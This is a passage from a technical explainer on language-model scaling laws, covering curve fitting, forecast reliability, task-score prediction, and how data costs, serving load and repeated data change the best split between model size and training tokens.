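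A second search finds the highest and lowest losses that any near-best fit predicts for a larger run. In the invented data set, every fit within 1 per cent of the best predicts a loss between 0.12 and 0.24 at 3 × 10²³ operations. Finding each end of the range took less than a minute.

The guarantee covers only fits of the chosen equation, but the invented data came from a different curve, which has no floor and whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along. At 3 × 10²³ operations this curve gives a loss of about 0.045, far below the guaranteed range. The fitted law has a single exponent, so it can match the bend only by approaching a floor. The best fit missed the ten points by about 6 per cent on average, which is well above the noise and was a warning sign. A developer should check for such misses before relying on any range.

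The guarantee also depends on the limits set for each constant, the error measure, and the losses in the ladder, which usually come from one run each and would change with another random seed. It was not yet practical for Mlodozeniec and Frei to compute guaranteed forecast ranges for five-constant laws at tight tolerances, so the 14-fold and 146-fold gaps come from an ordinary search and are not guaranteed.

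### The parabola method

Because of these problems, many developers skip the five-constant fit and use DeepMind's parabola method, which only requires fitting a simple curve at each compute budget. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek among the method's users and shows that it gives wrong answers even on perfect data.

Loss plotted against the logarithm of model size is only approximately a parabola. If α and β differ, the curve is steeper on one side of its minimum, so a symmetrical parabola fitted to it has its minimum in the wrong place. Czech and colleagues generated noise-free losses from DeepMind's published law, with models from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size. Fitting parabolas to these losses gave the right exponent for D, but the recommended number of tokens was about 5 per cent too low at every budget. For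 a law with α three times β, it was about 23 per cent too low.

Testing only models between half and twice the best size nearly removes this bias. But loss varies little over that range. At 6 × 10²¹ operations, a model twice the best size has a loss only about 0.01 higher than one of the best size, and noise that large can hide the minimum.

A larger problem with real ladders is that many of their runs are not centred on the best size. Czech and colleagues read the Llama 3 runs off Meta's published chart and applied both methods at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the budget of the largest Llama 3 model. The parabolas put the best number of tokens about 60 per cent higher than the direct fit did. If the direct fit is right, following the parabolas would waste 6.5 per cent of the budget, or about 1.4 million dollars. After they removed budgets where the runs were off-centre or the valley was barely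 curved, the two methods nearly agreed.

The direct fit isn't ground truth either, because both methods extrapolate by a factor of 3,800 from the largest run in the Llama 3 ladder, which used 10²² operations. Near-equal fits already diverge at a factor of 300. The agreement after cleaning is better evidence than the dollar figure.

Czech and colleagues also make the direct fit easier. Once α and β are fixed, the law is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds their best values exactly. The search then involves two numbers instead of five, and a program can check a dense grid of them. This shortcut does not work with the standard logarithmic error, which Mlodozeniec and Frei have informally found to extrapolate better. The grid may also contain many pairs of exponents that fit almost as well as the best one.

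### Other curves

All these methods assume that loss follows a power law. To test this, researchers have to fit a different curve to the same runs. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves, a + b·e^(−cx), which also have three constants and a floor. They trained small models on real text and on random walks, which are sequences made by hopping between linked points in a network. When they fitted loss against the amount of data, the power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller in every case. When they fitted loss against model size, it was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception.

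A power law easily fits language model losses better than an exponential curve does, because an exponential reaches its floor abruptly and the losses fall slowly. But over a short range, a power law with a small exponent is almost indistinguishable from a log-linear curve, in which the loss falls by the same amount each time the data doubles.

Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, made that comparison. They trained models of 14 million and 92 million parameters on transcripts of speech recorded around young children, and on synthetic dialogue written for a two-year-old. They used eight training set sizes, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. Before looking at the results, they set five criteria for an adequate power law, including a close match to the data, accurate predictions for a size left out of the fit, and a clear advantage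 over other curves.

The loss improved with more data overall, but none of the main fits met all the criteria. For the smaller model on the recorded speech, the power law accounted for 96.5 per cent of the weighted variation in loss (R² = 0.965). But the log-linear curve had a better AICc, at 58.5 against 71.9 for the power law. AICc measures how closely a curve fits, with a penalty for extra constants, and lower scores are better. Feng and Frank also left out one data size at a time and predicted its loss from the others. In typical cases, at most two of the eight predictions fell within two standard deviations of the measured loss.

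Part of the gap in AICc comes from the penalty for the power law's third constant, which is large with only eight points. The training recipe may also have changed the curve's shape, because the fixed settings were never the best ones in a separate tuning test and may have suited some data sizes better than others. Feng and Frank do not conclude that power laws are wrong in general, but their result shows that a high R² is weak evidence, since almost any smooth falling curve will produce one.

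The log-linear curve must eventually fail, because with enough data it would predict a loss below zero. So even if it fits the existing runs better than another curve, it may predict the loss of a much larger run less accurately.

Barkeshli and colleagues also object to the five-constant law, which they consider poorly supported by theory. They refitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size and found data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the law assumes the same exponent for every size. The separate fits had about a sixth of the squared error, though they used many more constants. A small neural network that learned to predict loss from N and D roughly halved the error on runs left out of the fit.

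They recommend replacing the law with such a network, which is reasonable for interpolation. But they chose the left-out runs at random from the same range, so the test is weak evidence about extrapolation, and nothing in a network's design ensures sensible predictions outside its data. The recommended split hardly changed, with the best N growing as C^0.48 under the network and C^0.51 under the law.

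### Can theory supply the exponent?

If researchers knew the exponent in advance, they would need only two runs to find the floor in the invented example. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) try to calculate the exponent for data from the text, without fitting learning curves.

The argument is about how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−b). A sample of D tokens contains random noise of about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect only links stronger than that. Setting the two equal shows that the useful distance grows as D^(1/(2b)). Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict, and the gap between the model's uncertainty and its minimum shrinks as n^(−g). The reducible loss therefore falls as D^(−g/(2b)).

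For TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, the measured values of g (0.325) and b (0.88) give an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, the exponent was 0.141 ± 0.025. Both exponents were consistent with the learning curves of small models over most of the tested range.

That is a notable success, but it doesn't narrow the choice much. The three laws in the invented example had exponents of 0.129, 0.155 and 0.181, so an uncertainty of 0.025 either way covers a range about as wide as the spread among them. The predicted values are also at most about half the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.366. Some of that gap is probably because the text is different and because Cagnetta and colleagues compared their slope with the whole loss, without subtracting a floor.

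The theory assumes data is the only limit, and the useful distance in the experiments was only a few tens of tokens. It gives no exponent for model size, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that this exponent depends on the recipe. On real text it was about 0.35 with standard settings and about 0.5 with a different rule for scaling initial values and learning rates, though some other settings also changed. The theory also doesn't give A and B, so a developer who accepts it still has to measure the split.

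## How well fitted laws predict larger runs and task scores

When two laws fit the existing runs almost equally well, a researcher has to train a larger model and compare its loss with their forecasts to find out which is right. Several groups tested laws this way in 2026. One law was almost exactly right at 300 times the compute of the runs used to fit it, while another became inaccurate at about 1.5 times the compute of its own.

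### The Delphi forecast

Marin is an open project that trains language models. Its *About Delphi* describes the Delphi suite, which consists of a recipe that turns a compute budget into a model configuration, models trained with that recipe using 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, and a scaling law fitted to the smaller models. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens. The team publicly registered a forecast of its final loss before the run, so nobody could pick a favourable fit afterwards. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and was within 0.2 per cent of the result.

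The re-estimated DeepMind law gives a rough idea of how hard this prediction was. Under that law, multiplying compute by 300 to reach 10²³ operations lowers the best loss from about 2.41 to 2.03, so a forecast of no improvement would have been 19 per cent too high. An error of 0.2 per cent is a difference in loss of about 0.004, the same as the reduction from using 11 per cent more compute. Delphi's text differs from DeepMind's, so its losses do too, but the proportions are probably similar.

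A law extrapolates smoothly only if the small runs and the large one are equally well trained, so the training recipe matters. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warm-up of the same length, which penalised the short runs. In Delphi, the warm-up always takes the first 10 per cent of the run, and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20 per cent. Its optimizer keeps each weight matrix at its initial overall size, so developers don't have to tune weight decay, a setting that shrinks parameters during training.

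The team also set the learning rate by taking a known rule for transferring settings between model sizes and multiplying the result by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of tokens in the run and T₀ is 2.5 billion. This factor alone divides the learning rate by about 1.4 for a run of 7 billion tokens and by about 5 for the largest run.

### Why an accurate loss does not confirm the split

The Delphi forecast tested only the total loss of one model, so it cannot show how much of that loss comes from limited model size (N) and how much from limited training data (D). A series of runs at a single ratio of D to N has the same limitation.

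The best split between model size and training data is also hard to find because the loss changes little near it. Under the re-estimated DeepMind law, at 10²³ operations, any model between about 0.6 and 1.7 times the best size has a loss within 0.2 per cent of the lowest, even though tokens per parameter vary more than eightfold over that range. A model four times the best size would have a loss about 1.3 per cent higher, which is easy to detect, but training it would take as much compute as the original run.

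Marin's held-out runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations all use the model sizes its recipe gives as best. They test how loss falls with more compute when model size follows the recipe, but not whether other sizes would do better. The evidence on how to divide compute between model size and training data comes from smaller budgets, where the team trained models of many sizes. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a model trained on about one token per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest Delphi model. This is a poor use of its compute budget, but it shows how much training on too little text raises loss.

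The cost of splitting compute wrongly between model size and training data is also hard to estimate. Czech and colleagues estimate that relying on parabola fits at the scale of Llama 3 would waste $1.4 million of compute, with a 90 per cent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million.

Marin's second forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, of which only 16 billion process each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252. The actual loss was lower, which is good for the model's developers but still an error in the forecast. The split between model size and training data is also harder to define for such a model. If compute depends only on the active parameters, 10²³ operations are enough to train on about a trillion tokens. That is 65 tokens per active parameter but only 8 per parameter overall, so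 a rule of 20 tokens per parameter could imply that the model had too much text or too little, depending on which parameters are counted.

### Tuning the small models

Many researchers distrust laws fitted to models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues argue that the small models behind these laws were badly tuned. They fitted laws to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 and 134 million to check their methods, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. At each size they tried many random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate.

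| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy for a reliable fit |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolates weakly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need so many attempts because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The chance that none of four attempts comes that close is therefore 72 per cent for the small model and 27 per cent for the larger one. With 16 attempts, the chances fall to 27 per cent and 0.5 per cent. At four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is a loss of about 0.28 nats per token, much more than the differences that must be measured to fit a scaling law.

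Lourie and colleagues expect the error remaining after M random attempts to shrink as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, the number of independent directions in which the settings matter near the best combination. This is because the nearest of M random points in γ dimensions is about M^(−1/γ) from the best combination, and loss rises with the square of that distance. Quadrupling the attempts halves the error if γ is 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth if γ is 1. In the experiments, γ fell towards 1 as models grew.

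Poor tuning at small sizes makes a forecast too optimistic. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line on logarithmic axes to the reducible losses of four models, each twice the size of the last, and extends it by two more doublings. If the smallest model's loss is 1 per cent too high, the line becomes steeper and the forecast is 0.8 per cent too low. The same error in the second model's loss lowers the forecast by only 0.1 per cent, and in the third and fourth it raises the forecast by 0.6 and 1.3 per cent. Lourie and colleagues therefore propose tuning the middle sizes less, though they have not yet tested this.

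Thorough tuning is practical at these sizes because compute grows with the square of model size when parameters and tokens grow together. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 combinations of settings at each of the four fitted sizes takes about a third as much compute as the billion-parameter run.

Other choices mattered less, except for lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, which cut the squared error on the test models by 98 per cent. Porian and colleagues found that this matters far less for the split between model size and data. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and data halved the error.

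Counting parameters in six different ways gave six reasonable laws. This is consistent with Pearce and Song, because laws fitted under either way of counting can match the losses well and still give different splits between model size and training data.

The floor was the least reliable part of the fitted law. Lourie and colleagues estimated the law several times independently, each time using 128 runs at every fitted size. The estimates agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. At a large enough scale, the floor makes up most of a law's prediction.

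The choice between a shared loss floor and separate ones mattered in a comparison of two designs for transformers, the standard type of language model. The designs place the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range, either before or after each block of computation. Placing them before the block gave lower losses at the sizes tested. The fits predicted that placing them after the block would become better at some larger size if each design had its own floor, but not if both shared one. A shared floor is the more natural assumption if the floor comes from the unpredictability of the text, which is the same for both designs.

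### Laws with bends

The five-constant law assumes that each exponent is the same at every scale. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a more flexible equation, built from power laws whose exponents can change. With one input x and one bend, the basic piece is

y = a + b·x^(−c)·[1 + (x^g/d)^(1/f)]^(−f)

When x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and y falls towards the floor a with exponent c. When x is large, the bracket shrinks as x^(−g), so the exponent becomes c + g. The constant d sets where the bend occurs, and f sets how gradual it is. The full equation combines pieces of this form and takes several inputs, including model size, tokens and the learning rate.

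Caballero and colleagues fitted this equation and several others to small runs and compared their predictions for larger ones. The unified equation was the most accurate on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks, and the five-constant law was never the most accurate. The table gives the typical error for some of the language results. "Flexible" is a version with the bends but without the floor or the separate limits for each input.

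| Held-out runs | Five-constant law | Flexible | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, DeepMind's Chinchilla runs | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Loss, transformers with a constant learning rate | 7.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Loss, recurrent networks with a constant learning rate | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Common-sense test errors, recurrent networks | 5.2% | 26.5% | 1.2% |

The flexible version can match any smooth curve as closely as the unified one can, so flexibility does not explain the gap between them. In the last row, the flexible version did far worse than the simple law. A version with a floor and separate limits had an error of 0.44 per cent on the Chinchilla runs, against 0.38 per cent for the full equation. That difference is within the uncertainty, so the floor and separate limits account for most of the gain there. All of these scores measure errors in predicted losses or test results, not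 in the split between model size and training data, although the unified equation can also give a split.

Bends in scaling curves limit how far any fitted law can extrapolate. Caballero and colleagues simulated a task on which a network shows no progress for hundreds of steps and then improves quickly. Even without noise, a fit could predict performance past the bend only if some of the fitted runs came close to it.

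### Robot models

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested similar equations on a world model for robots. RoboJEPA takes camera images and a planned series of movements and predicts a compressed description of what the cameras will show next. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual descriptions over nine steps.

Zholus and colleagues trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, using up to 9.5 × 10²² operations. They kept the lowest error at each compute budget and fitted four equations to the results from models with up to 2 billion parameters. They then used the equations to predict the errors of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

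| Equation | Miss on a real robot arm | Miss in simulated kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Second-order power law, whose exponent changes steadily | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Power law with one bend | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| Unified law with one bend | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

The errors are around 0.2, so even the largest is only about 3 per cent. The unified law, which did very well in its own paper's comparison, came last in the simulated kitchens. Compute was its only input here, so a structure designed to combine several inputs was of little use.

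The four equations depend only on compute, so they predict the error of the best model at a given budget but not how to split that budget between parameters and data. Zholus and colleagues also chose their law because it best predicted the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so those models are not an independent test of it. Testing its prediction for a still larger model would provide stronger evidence.

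The best-performing equation is E + A·C^(α − γ ln C). With the constants fitted to the simulated kitchens, the error above the floor E falls with an exponent of about 0.18 at 10²⁰ operations and about 0.47 at 10²³. Below roughly 10¹⁸ operations, the error rises with compute on the same curve, which makes no sense. None of the runs was that small, but the equation clearly describes only a limited range.

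The fitted floors differ much more than the predictions do. For the simulated kitchens, the floor is 0.075 under the ordinary power law and 0.171 under the second-order law. If the largest models have an error of about 0.18, the first floor leaves room to remove more than half of it, and the second less than a tenth. Zholus and colleagues conclude that RoboJEPA is close to saturation under its current training and data, partly because the bent power law gives nearly the same floor as the second-order law. But the fitted floor fell when they later changed only the last phase of training, training the model to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. The floor therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the data.

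### Where a law stopped

Physicists use neural networks to approximate the lowest-energy state of many interacting quantum particles, which is too complex to write down exactly. Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States*, measured the networks' error with a score that is zero for the exact state. In networks with two to eight layers, the score fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of 1.29 for the easiest of four magnetic systems and 0.40 for the hardest.

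They then added layers, up to 20, for one system. Compute is proportional to the number of layers, so the system's fitted exponent of 0.86 implied that going from 8 layers to 20 would cut the score by about 55 per cent. But the improvement began to level off after 12 layers, at 1.5 times the compute of the largest network in the main experiments.

Rende and colleagues suspect that the levelling off comes from the optimizer, which may fail to find good settings for very deep networks. They doubt that sampling is the main cause, because training with 25 per cent more random samples per step produced the same levelling off, although so small an increase is a weak test. With a better training procedure, the power law might hold for deeper networks. Until then, a researcher who relied on it would plan a network of about 40 layers to match a result that a smaller network reached by building the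 physical system's symmetry into its design.

Both this failure and the Delphi result suggest that how well a fitted law predicts larger runs depends on whether the training recipe still works at that scale. How much larger those runs are than the fitted ones is a poor guide by itself.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Developers want models that do well on tasks, but task scores are harder to forecast than loss. Lourie and colleagues cite their own 2025 finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. On the rest, scores may stay near chance and then jump, fall as models grow, or fall and then recover.

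They get around this problem with a 2025 result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Models pretrained on the same text have equal capabilities when their losses are equal, even if they differ in size, design, hyperparameters or tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues checked this on a few easy benchmarks with their two transformer designs, and the scores of both fell on a single curve when plotted against loss.

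If loss determines ability, the division between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss also gives the best scores for the budget, so the developer doesn't need a separate scaling law for each task. But the result linking loss to ability covers only pretraining on one mixture of text, so it does not apply to models that differ in later training, as GPT-4o and o3 did, or to a developer who changes the mixture to get more tokens.

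### Predicting scores in two steps

To predict a task score, a developer can first predict the model's loss on the task and then convert it into a score. The first step works because loss improves gradually even when the score does not move, as can happen when a model must get 50 tokens in a row right to answer a problem correctly.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance of a correct answer |
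|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 36% |

Real problems have many correct solutions, so the rise is less extreme, but the pattern is common. Marin found that Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations scored close to chance on several benchmarks, while the probabilities they gave to correct answers rose smoothly. Marin fits its law to those probabilities, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert them into scores on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and the school mathematics test GSM8K.

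The curve for the second step comes from a pool of outside models, which presumably trained on different text, so models with equal loss may not have equal ability. Measuring loss on the task itself instead of on general text should reduce this mismatch, but two models with the same task loss could still get different scores.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used two-step prediction on 30 benchmarks. They fitted laws to small models, starting at 190 million parameters, and predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. For several benchmarks, including MMLU, the error was about 2 to 3 per cent of the score.

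Benchmark scores also fluctuate during training. In a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on one science test varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 saved checkpoints, so a forecast closer than that to the final score was probably lucky. Heineman and colleagues measured this noise for the 13-billion-parameter model and found that noisier benchmarks had larger forecasting errors. The correlation was 0.65, so noise accounts for about 43 per cent of the variation in error between benchmarks. Averaging scores over several checkpoints reduces the noise, as does measuring the model's probabilities instead of whether its answers are right.

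Sometimes a developer only needs to know which of two options will be better at scale. Heineman and colleagues used models of up to 750 million parameters to rank 25 collections of training text, then checked the ranking against models with about a billion parameters. Small models ranked the collections more reliably on benchmarks where the differences between models were large compared with the noise. The ratio of differences to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with the reliability of the ranking, while the size of the differences or the noise alone predicted it poorly.

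### Giving small models hints

If every small model scores zero on a test, there is no trend to extend to larger models. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues make the test gradually easier until the small models score above zero. For example, they put a worked solution in the prompt and hide a random share of its words. With half the words visible, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 per cent on GSM8K. Without hints, the models stayed near zero until 10²² operations, about a thousand times as much compute.

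Van Adrichem and colleagues then fit one equation to all the scores:

accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l)·σ(β₁c + β₂H + β₃))

Here c is the base-10 logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The constants l and u are the curve's lower and upper limits, and F is the score of a model that has not begun to improve. One unit of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁). Results on the hinted tests show how fast accuracy rises with compute, and setting H to zero then gives a forecast for the original test.

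The largest Delphi model scored 25.9 per cent on GSM8K. The hinted law, fitted to models trained on at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, predicted this score to within 3 points. An ordinary law fitted to the same models' scores without hints predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models trained on up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

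The method needs either worked solutions or a stronger model. The 3-point result used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could see the solution and influenced each token the small models chose. Even the better forecast is much less precise than the loss forecast for the same model, since 3 points is more than a tenth of that model's score.

Robot models' scores can also depend heavily on how the models are trained. In simulation, RoboJEPA's ability to reach a target position rose steadily with compute from about 10²⁰ operations. When an obstacle blocked the direct path, larger models trained with the original recipe often did worse than smaller ones, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. After Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict ten steps ahead, the scores followed compute closely, with a sharp rise around 10²¹ operations. On a task that required pushing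 an object, no model succeeded until about 10²² operations. A series of runs that stopped at 10²¹ would have shown prediction error falling but no successes on that task.

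## How paid data, repeated data and serving costs change the split

The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of training operations. The calculation assumes that text is free, unlimited and uniform in quality, and it leaves out the cost of running the trained model. A developer who has to buy text, reuse it or serve many users needs a different split.

The condition for the best split, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, extends easily to costs other than training compute. At the best split, an extra dollar reduces loss by the same amount whether the developer spends it on parameters or on text. The ratio of the left side to the right side must therefore equal the ratio of the spending that grows with N to the spending that grows with D. Training compute grows with both, so the two sides are equal when it is the only cost.

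### When text costs money

Suppose each operation costs c and each token costs d to acquire. Training costs 6cND and the text costs dD, which grows with D but not with N. The condition becomes

βB/D^β = (1 + d/(6cN)) · αA/N^α

The fraction d/(6cN) is the price of a token divided by the cost of training on it once. When tokens are more expensive, the best split uses less text and a larger model, which leaves a larger data term.

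This example uses invented prices of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations and 4 cents per million tokens. With Besiroglu and colleagues' re-estimated constants, the compute-optimal run at about 6 × 10²¹ operations costs $6,000 in compute and $5,760 in text. The table compares this run with the best run for the same total of $11,760.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute | Text | Predicted loss |
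|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal split | 7.0 billion | 144 billion | 21 | $6,000 | $5,760 | 2.172 |
| Best split at these prices | 13.9 billion | 95 billion | 7 | $7,950 | $3,810 | 2.161 |

The best model is twice as large and trains on a third less text. The gain of 0.011 is about what 19 per cent more compute would bring at the compute-optimal split.

The price of text matters less for large models, because each token costs more to process. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens costs 42 cents, so paying 4 cents for those tokens changes the condition for the best split by less than 10 per cent. Text written by paid experts could cost thousands of times as much, which would still far exceed the cost of processing it.

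### When many people will use the model

Answering a request takes only a forward pass, about 2N operations for each token the model reads or writes. If the model will process T tokens over its lifetime, serving adds 2NT operations. This cost grows with N but not with D, so the condition tilts the other way:

αA/N^α = (1 + T/(3D)) · βB/D^β

Serving three tokens takes as much compute as training on one. If the model serves as many tokens as it was trained on, the bracket is 1.33. If it serves a tenth as many, the compute-optimal split is nearly right.

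Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, introduced this calculation. They fix the loss a developer wants and look for the model that reaches it with the fewest operations in training and serving combined. Here is the same calculation for the 7-billion-parameter model above, if it will serve a trillion tokens:

| | Compute-optimal split | Best split with serving |
|---|---|---|
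| Parameters | 7.0 billion | 3.35 billion |
| Training tokens | 144 billion | 388 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 21 | 116 |
| Training operations | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 7.8 × 10²¹ |
| Serving operations | 13.9 × 10²¹ | 6.7 × 10²¹ |
| Total | 19.9 × 10²¹ | 14.5 × 10²¹ |

Both models have a predicted loss of 2.172. The smaller one takes 30 per cent more compute to train, but the total is 27 per cent lower.

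In an example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text instead saves 28 per cent of the total compute. This calculation uses DeepMind's original constants, which already lead to too much text. The re-estimated constants change this split too, to a model of about 11.7 billion parameters and 4.2 times as much text, which saves 43 per cent.

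An operation also costs more in serving than in training, because a model writes its output one token at a time, which leaves most of the hardware idle. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips run at 50 per cent of capacity in training and 1 per cent while generating text, so an operation takes 50 times as much chip time in generation. Cheaper chips and lower-precision arithmetic offset part of this. For a model of 70-billion-parameter quality that serves 2 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal split is only 1.3 per cent above the minimum in operations but 36 per cent above the minimum in cost.

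### Very long training in practice

Developers train small models on far more text than the 20-token rule suggests. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1 trillion tokens (about 140 per parameter), Llama 2 of the same size on 2 trillion (about 290) and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion (about 1,900). According to Patel and Han, developers train the strongest models of 2026 on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text to save compute during deployment and reinforcement learning, both of which require the model to generate a lot of text.

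Under the serving condition with the re-estimated constants, training Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens would be the best choice if people were going to run about 190 trillion tokens through it. A service handling 500 billion tokens a day would reach that total in about a year. The developer has to guess the demand before training starts.

The fitted laws are also least reliable at these ratios. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 1,000 tokens per parameter for most sizes and up to 10,000 for the smallest. The loss kept falling, which contradicts an earlier suggestion that small models eventually stop benefiting from more text, but it fell more slowly than a law fitted to ordinary ratios predicts. Fitting the law only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter gave a loss floor of 0.17, while fitting it to all the runs gave 1.45. None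 of the fits matched the 150-million-parameter runs well. A developer who uses an ordinary fit to choose the split will therefore expect too much from extra text and make the model too small.

### Many attempts at each question

A smaller model can also make more attempts at a question for the same serving cost. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes these attempts into account when choosing between model size and training data. It measures the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each succeeds with probability p. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts for the cost of one by a 70-billion-parameter model. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of being right, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the ten is right.

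Their law adds a term G/k^γ to the loss. With a fixed budget per question, k shrinks as the model grows, and the condition for the best split becomes

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

The last term again favours a smaller model trained on more text. Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and tested them on eight easy tasks. New models they trained in the range the law predicted to be best beat models with the compute-optimal split at the same inference budget. The advantage lasted after fine-tuning, although models trained for very long were harder to fine-tune.

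The measure counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so it suits tasks where a program can check answers, such as coding. Without a reliable check, the developer still has to pick the right answer out of ten. Extra attempts also don't help with problems the small model can never solve. Roberts and colleagues' forecasts extend to 10²⁵ operations, more than 10,000 times the compute of any run in the fit.

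### Reading the same text more than once

The serving calculation assumes that the developer can always find more text. In many languages and specialist subjects there isn't enough, so the model has to train on the same text several times. Each complete pass through the text is called an epoch.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out what repeated text is worth. In their law, U unique tokens read once and then R more times count as

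D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

tokens of new text. They estimated R\* as about 15. Four passes over 25 billion tokens then count as 93 billion new tokens, close to the 100 billion that the model processes. Sixteen passes count as 262 billion instead of 400 billion, and no number of passes can count for more than 400 billion. Measured losses supported this for small numbers of passes. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once.

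Muennighoff and colleagues used a similar formula for parameters, in which extra parameters also lose value once a model is larger than the best size for its unique text. In their fit, extra parameters lost value faster than repeated tokens, so they advised developers short of text to train smaller models for more passes. They tested this advice with 25 billion unique tokens and about 9.3 × 10²¹ operations. The journal version, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025), gives a loss of 2.359 for a model with 6.34 billion parameters and 9.7 passes, and 2.376 for one with 8.67 billion parameters and 7.1 passes.

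### Borrowed constants

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) gave the opposite advice in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* and traced the disagreement to the constants E, A, B, α and β. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken these from DeepMind's runs on the web-text collection C4. Their own runs also used C4, but with a different tokenizer, preprocessing and training code.

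The 29 runs with a single pass test the constants without any effect from repetition. In those runs, the borrowed constants explained 71.1 per cent of the variation in loss, and constants refitted to the same runs explained 98.9 per cent. Across all 182 runs, the plain law with refitted constants explained 86.1 per cent, even though it treats repeated text as new. The borrowed constants explained only 79.1 per cent, even with both of Muennighoff and colleagues' corrections added.

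The corrections had mostly compensated for the bad borrowed constants. With those constants, extra parameters lost value quickly, with a constant of 5.3 compared with an R\* of 15 for text. After the refit, that constant was about 3,300, so extra parameters kept nearly all their value. At 25 billion unique tokens, the law switched from favouring smaller models to favouring larger ones.

The smaller model won in the 2023 experiment, which seems to contradict this. But another set of constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the same study gives a best single-pass size of about 5.5 billion parameters for that much compute, so the winning model, at 6.34 billion, was already somewhat larger than that estimate. A comparison of two models with a gap of 0.017 between them cannot show whether it is better to go larger or smaller.

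### A penalty for overfitting

In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, repeated text loses its value but never does harm. In practice, overfitting can raise the loss on new text after many passes. The researchers left this effect out on purpose because a developer can stop training when the loss stops falling. But a planner still needs to know in advance when that will happen, or the compute set aside for the remaining passes will be wasted.

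Lovelace and colleagues count every repeated token as new text and add a separate penalty for repetition. The simplest version has one extra constant, P:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

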